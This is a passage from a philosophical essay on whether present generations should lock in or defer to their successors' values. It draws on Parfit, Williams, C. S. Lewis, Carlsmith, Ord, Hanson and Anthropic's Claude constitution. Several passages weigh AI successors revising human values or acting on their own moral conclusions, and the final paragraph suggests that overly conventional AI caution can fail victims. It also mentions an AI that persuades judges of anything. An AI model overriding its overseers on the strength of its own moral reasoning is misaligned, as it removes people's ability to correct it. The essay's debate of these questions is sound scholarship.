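The two cases differ mainly in what happens to the peasants. The socialist gives them land to use as they like, while the defender of serfdom keeps control over them. A similar distinction applies to whole generations. A generation that forbids its successors to own slaves restricts them to protect the people they might own, whereas forbidding them to change the official religion mostly protects the earlier generation's own opinions.

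It also matters whether successors can undo the restriction, and whether it affects their circumstances or their minds. The older Russian loses his land under the document, but he can still think that his younger self was a fool. If the young man had instead hired a surgeon to make him incapable of losing his ideals, he could never have discovered that they were mistaken.

Parfit also asks how much weight people should give to values they expect to hold later. He takes an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man who loves risk and strong emotions expects to care about security and status in twenty years. Parfit thinks the young man can't give those later values equal weight while believing they are worthless. If the young man thought he was growing wiser and could predict the change, he would in effect have changed his mind already.

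But Parfit also saw reason to doubt that the best-justified values happen to be the ones he holds now. Someone who took this doubt seriously would give the values of anyone they thought equally likely to be right as much weight as their own. Parfit says he can feel drawn to either view.

### Resisting

People who expect their successors to be worse judges have an obvious reason to resist them. Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2006) considers the harder case of judges who seem wiser than we are. Benevolent, reasonable aliens arrive on Earth with much more experience than humans have of running peaceful societies. They have found that strong attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans want to collaborate and others to resist.

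Williams argues that people who collaborate with the aliens on principle may be unable to stop at collaboration. Suppose the aliens study human history fairly and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. The collaborators might be reluctant to agree, but by their own standards this reluctance could be another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

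Williams doesn't think people matter from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view. People matter to people, and no higher authority can overrule them. For the same reason, he distrusts ideal observers like Firth's. Anyone who felt every creature's suffering as vividly as their own would be in an unendurable nightmare, he says, and really acting on that view would lead us to annihilate the planet if we could. Metzinger's benevolent AI comes close to the same conclusion. Williams could reject its argument without finding a false premise, because he denies that humanity has to justify its existence to such an observer.

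Racists also side with their own group, so Williams has to explain how favoring humans is different. He says that when racists had to justify themselves, they falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. In his view, by contrast, "it's a human being" is a reason to rescue someone from a fire without any claim about their abilities. Julian Savulescu has objected that species membership is arbitrary too, and that Williams underestimates how similar favoring humans is to racism and sexism. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against both objections. Williams accepts that appeals to group loyalty often come with lies, coercion and violence.

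Loyalty to humanity also gives less guidance about descendants than about aliens, because post-human descendants might be the children or copies of people alive today and might think of themselves as part of humanity. It doesn't settle disputes among humans either, such as those among Saffin, Sewall and Adam. Williams gives people a good reason to defend their existence and much of their way of life, but less reason to reject a moral correction that threatens neither. He thinks critics of the human prejudice are often right about particular ways we treat animals.

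C. S. Lewis worried more about people who could control what everyone after them valued than about wiser judges. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith discusses at length, Lewis imagined a time when a few hundred "conditioners" could shape human nature at will and would decide the values of all later generations. Those generations might have wonderful machines, but they would be weaker than earlier people because the conditioners had already decided what their descendants would do with the machines.

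Parents have always shaped their children's values, but C. S. Lewis thought they usually passed on a morality they believed they had to follow too. He compared a Roman father who sincerely teaches his son that it is sweet to die for one's country to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who taught this only because he found such sons useful would be like a poultry-keeper raising birds for purposes they know nothing about. The conditioners would be like the poultry-keeper, because they would regard morality as something they produce. Lewis concluded that rulers can avoid tyranny only if they believe in objective value.

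Carlsmith objects that this may make us want moral realism to be true but isn't evidence for it. The argument would also imply that, if there is no objective morality, any parent who teaches a small child to share is a tyrant, because the child has no settled values for the parent to respect.

He also thinks C. S. Lewis overlooks the difference between creating a new person and changing an existing one. Suppose you can create either Alice, who will care only about paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy and beauty and be glad to exist. If you choose Bob, you largely determine what he will do, but he is no less free than someone whose character has other causes. Breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain to make her like Bob would be different, because Alice already exists and doesn't want to change.

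This distinction helps but isn't enough, because the willing digital servants that Forethought describes would also be glad to exist. Carlsmith accepts that a dictator who filled the future with loyal copies of himself could still be a tyrant, and that creators might owe the beings they create more than a life those beings are glad to have. For people who already exist, he thinks consent and method matter. He would be happy for someone to try to change his values with a thought experiment, but not by adjusting his neurons.

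Carlsmith allows an exception for emergencies. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and you can stop him only with a dart that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks you may fire it at the Nazi, because he is about to commit murder, but not at someone peacefully stacking boxes of paperclips in her garden, however strange her values are.

Whether or not morality is objective, C. S. Lewis was therefore right to fear a small group with permanent control over other people's values. But the same fear applies to some attempts to prevent abhorrent conclusions. People today would be conditioners in Lewis's sense if they permanently fixed their descendants' values at those of 2026.

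### Accepting

Robin Hanson compares our position with that of our ancestors. Many of them would have been horrified by modern life, but few people today wish their ancestors had been able to prevent it. Our descendants may feel the same way about us. Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is really fear of a future full of strangers, and that people could have felt this fear in any age.

Some philosophers have argued for giving artificial successors moral independence. Regina Rini, in *Raising Good Robots* (2017), compared teaching them morality to bringing up children. Parents pass on their own values but have to accept that their children may revise them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2020 that anyone who creates machines with minds like ours should give them self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than their makers'. A digital servant with that freedom could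 come to object to its servitude, which would allow Railton's mechanism to work.

The comparison with parents is less reassuring if the successors, unlike children, don't inherit human feelings. A mind without sympathy might become cruel if we let it develop its own morality.

Hanson's comparison relies on people's approval of the changes that gave them their values, which is weak evidence that the changes were good. Some vetoes might also have helped. If people in 1900 had foreseen factory farming and permanently banned it, many people today would be grateful. The comparison is a good reason not to give any generation a veto over all later change, but it doesn't show that every restriction is wrong.

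Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, is happy to entrust the future to the next generation only if that generation can't do anything irreversible. Dai argues that later generations have so far been able to correct their predecessors' mistakes. A generation that could lock in its values for good, or damage the planet beyond repair, might prevent later generations from doing so.

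### Keeping options open

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, and then begin a *long reflection* on what kind of future would be best. He guessed that it would be worth spending centuries on this before making major irreversible changes. Most people could get on with their lives in the meantime.

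William MacAskill's recent writing on *viatopia* has a similar aim. A viatopia is a state of society from which people can steer towards a nearly ideal future. The people who build it don't need to know which morality is correct. They try to keep the risk of catastrophe low, preserve a variety of moral views, and help people argue and reflect well. Carlsmith also thinks our civilisation should become far wiser before it makes irrevocable choices, and that the process of choosing should be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate.

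A simple model shows when waiting makes sense. Let $p$ be the chance that a permanent choice made now would be right, and $q$ the chance that a choice made after long reflection would be right. Let $r$ be the chance that something goes permanently wrong during the wait. If we count a right choice as 1 and every other outcome as 0, waiting is better when

$$(1-r)\,q>p.$$

If reflection would raise the chance of choosing correctly from 30% to 60%, waiting is worthwhile as long as $r$ is below 50%. If it would raise the chance only to 35%, $r$ has to be below about 14%. The model leaves out partly good futures and the ordinary drawbacks of delay.

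Dai's doubts are mainly about $q$. In Dai's view, most people compete for status by displaying whatever virtues their community admires, and this competition shapes their moral views. They don't try to work out what is right through careful philosophical reasoning. Centuries of leisure might just give people more time to compete. AI advisers might not help much either, because they could learn to produce arguments that persuade people whether or not the arguments are good. Dai still thinks we should preserve our options, because we know so little about what is right.

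Hanson's objection is more about $r$. In 2021 he called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea", partly because it would seem to require something like a world government to stop every country, company and group of space colonists that wanted to go ahead. Such a government might encourage conformity and could be hard to remove when the reflection was over.

Ord's defenders can reply that the government would need to prevent only irreversible changes. But people would disagree about which changes were irreversible, and whoever settled the disagreements would have great power. If nobody had that power, one reckless group could make an irreversible change for everyone. People who want a viatopia therefore have to prevent some actions without putting anyone permanently in charge, and it isn't clear how to do this.

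### The last judge

Yudkowsky suggested a more limited safeguard for coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Before the AI acted, a *last judge* would examine the outcome it was about to produce and could veto it. The judge could not redesign the outcome, so they would have less opportunity to impose their own preferences on everyone else.

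A judge with present-day values would approve some terrible outcomes and veto some good ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the outcome is terrible, and that the judge would veto 95% of terrible outcomes but also 30% of good ones because they looked shocking. An approved outcome would then have less than a 1% chance of being terrible, but nearly three-quarters of vetoed outcomes would be good. Those mistaken vetoes are acceptable if the programmers can simply try again, but a very serious loss if there is no second chance.

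Saffin would probably have vetoed the Boston of 2026. He might have judged it better if someone had explained why people there had come to reject slavery. But a sufficiently persuasive AI might convince a judge to accept anything, so a judge who hears the AI's reasons may no longer be an independent check.

### Moral trade

People who don't expect everyone to converge on one morality may still be able to bargain. In *moral trade*, people with different values make agreements that improve the world by everyone's standards. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering.

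In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the same thing on a much larger scale. One group has ordinary moral views, and a smaller group believes in producing as much total happiness as possible. The first group could turn the Milky Way into its own kind of utopia, and the second could take all the other galaxies within reach. Because the first group has little use for more than one galaxy, each would get a future close to the best possible by its own standards, without anyone having to decide which morality was correct.

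Trade works less well if both groups always want more resources. It can't help a moral view that nobody with power holds, so it is less promising if only a few people control the future. If the majority makes all the rules, it might ban something that matters enormously to a minority.

Forethought is especially worried about threats. Suppose Alice doesn't care about animals but knows that Bob does. She could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, he is likely to think the world would have been better without her.

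Even a few threats could matter a great deal if people carried them out. Suppose that 1% of all resources go into carrying out threats and the other 99% into good things, and that a unit of resources spent on harm does $w$ times as much bad as a unit spent on good things does good. The total value is then

$$0.99-0.01w.$$

If $w=1$, the total is 0.98, compared with 1 if there were no threats. If $w=100$, it is $-0.01$, so the future is slightly worse than nothing. Forethought thinks it might be hard to design laws that reliably prevent such threats and that everyone would accept.

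Moral trade also doesn't guarantee anything to those who aren't part of the bargaining. Saffin and another slaveholder could have made a deal over Adam that both considered an improvement. If one group got its own galaxy and tortured people there for amusement, the division might satisfy everyone who had agreed to it, but not the victims. Forethought points out that a minority who cared about digital minds could pay others to treat those minds better, as long as this was cheap. That would help, but the victims' safety would depend on someone being willing to pay for it.

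### Cautious actions and open minds

People can take an unwelcome moral argument seriously without acting on it immediately. How cautious they should be depends partly on what would happen if they were wrong. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that animal farming is an atrocity can stop eating meat without giving up much, and can start again if the argument turns out to be bad. But giving the same chance to the claim that humanity should make way for happier beings wouldn't justify killing people, because nobody could undo the mistake.

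Caution therefore doesn't always favour existing customs. Saffin could have freed Adam while still unsure whether slavery was wrong. He would have lost some money by freeing Adam if slavery was permissible, but keeping him enslaved would have taken years of Adam's life if it was wrong. Refusing to consider Sewall's argument would not have made Saffin's conduct any safer, and it would have made his mistake harder to discover.

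*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, including how they should handle such arguments. Carlsmith helped to write it, as he mentions in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026). Anthropic wants Claude to approach moral questions with the same openness and rigour as unsettled factual ones, and to be able to reach new and controversial conclusions. But it also wants Claude to have a very strong default of behaving conventionally and respecting values that most people share, such as opposition to murder, torture and exploitation. Claude should treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with these values as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing that reasoning seems.

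This resembles the Moorean reply, with an added limit on behaviour. Anthropic says it gives priority to safety largely because it worries that its attempts to give Claude good values will fail. But it doesn't want its own mistakes to limit Claude's ethics, and if Claude comes to understand some moral question better than people do, Anthropic hopes Claude will use legitimate argument to help them understand it too.

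A commenter on *Claude’s new constitution*, a LessWrong discussion, calls Claude "a bizarre alien mind" and doubts that developers could currently make it reach the conclusions humans would reach after thinking for millennia. If the commenter is right, Anthropic has more reason to limit how far Claude acts on its own moral conclusions. People would also have less reason to defer to those conclusions, though they could still consider Claude's arguments on their merits.

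A default of following widely shared values is only as good as those values. An AI built in Massachusetts in 1700 with the same default might have treated slavery as normal. It could still have argued against slavery in public, as Sewall did, and perhaps helped Adam with his case in court. It would probably not have helped slaves escape, let alone rebel, as slaves later did in Haiti. The slaves, whom the shared values of the time did not protect, would have suffered from its caution.
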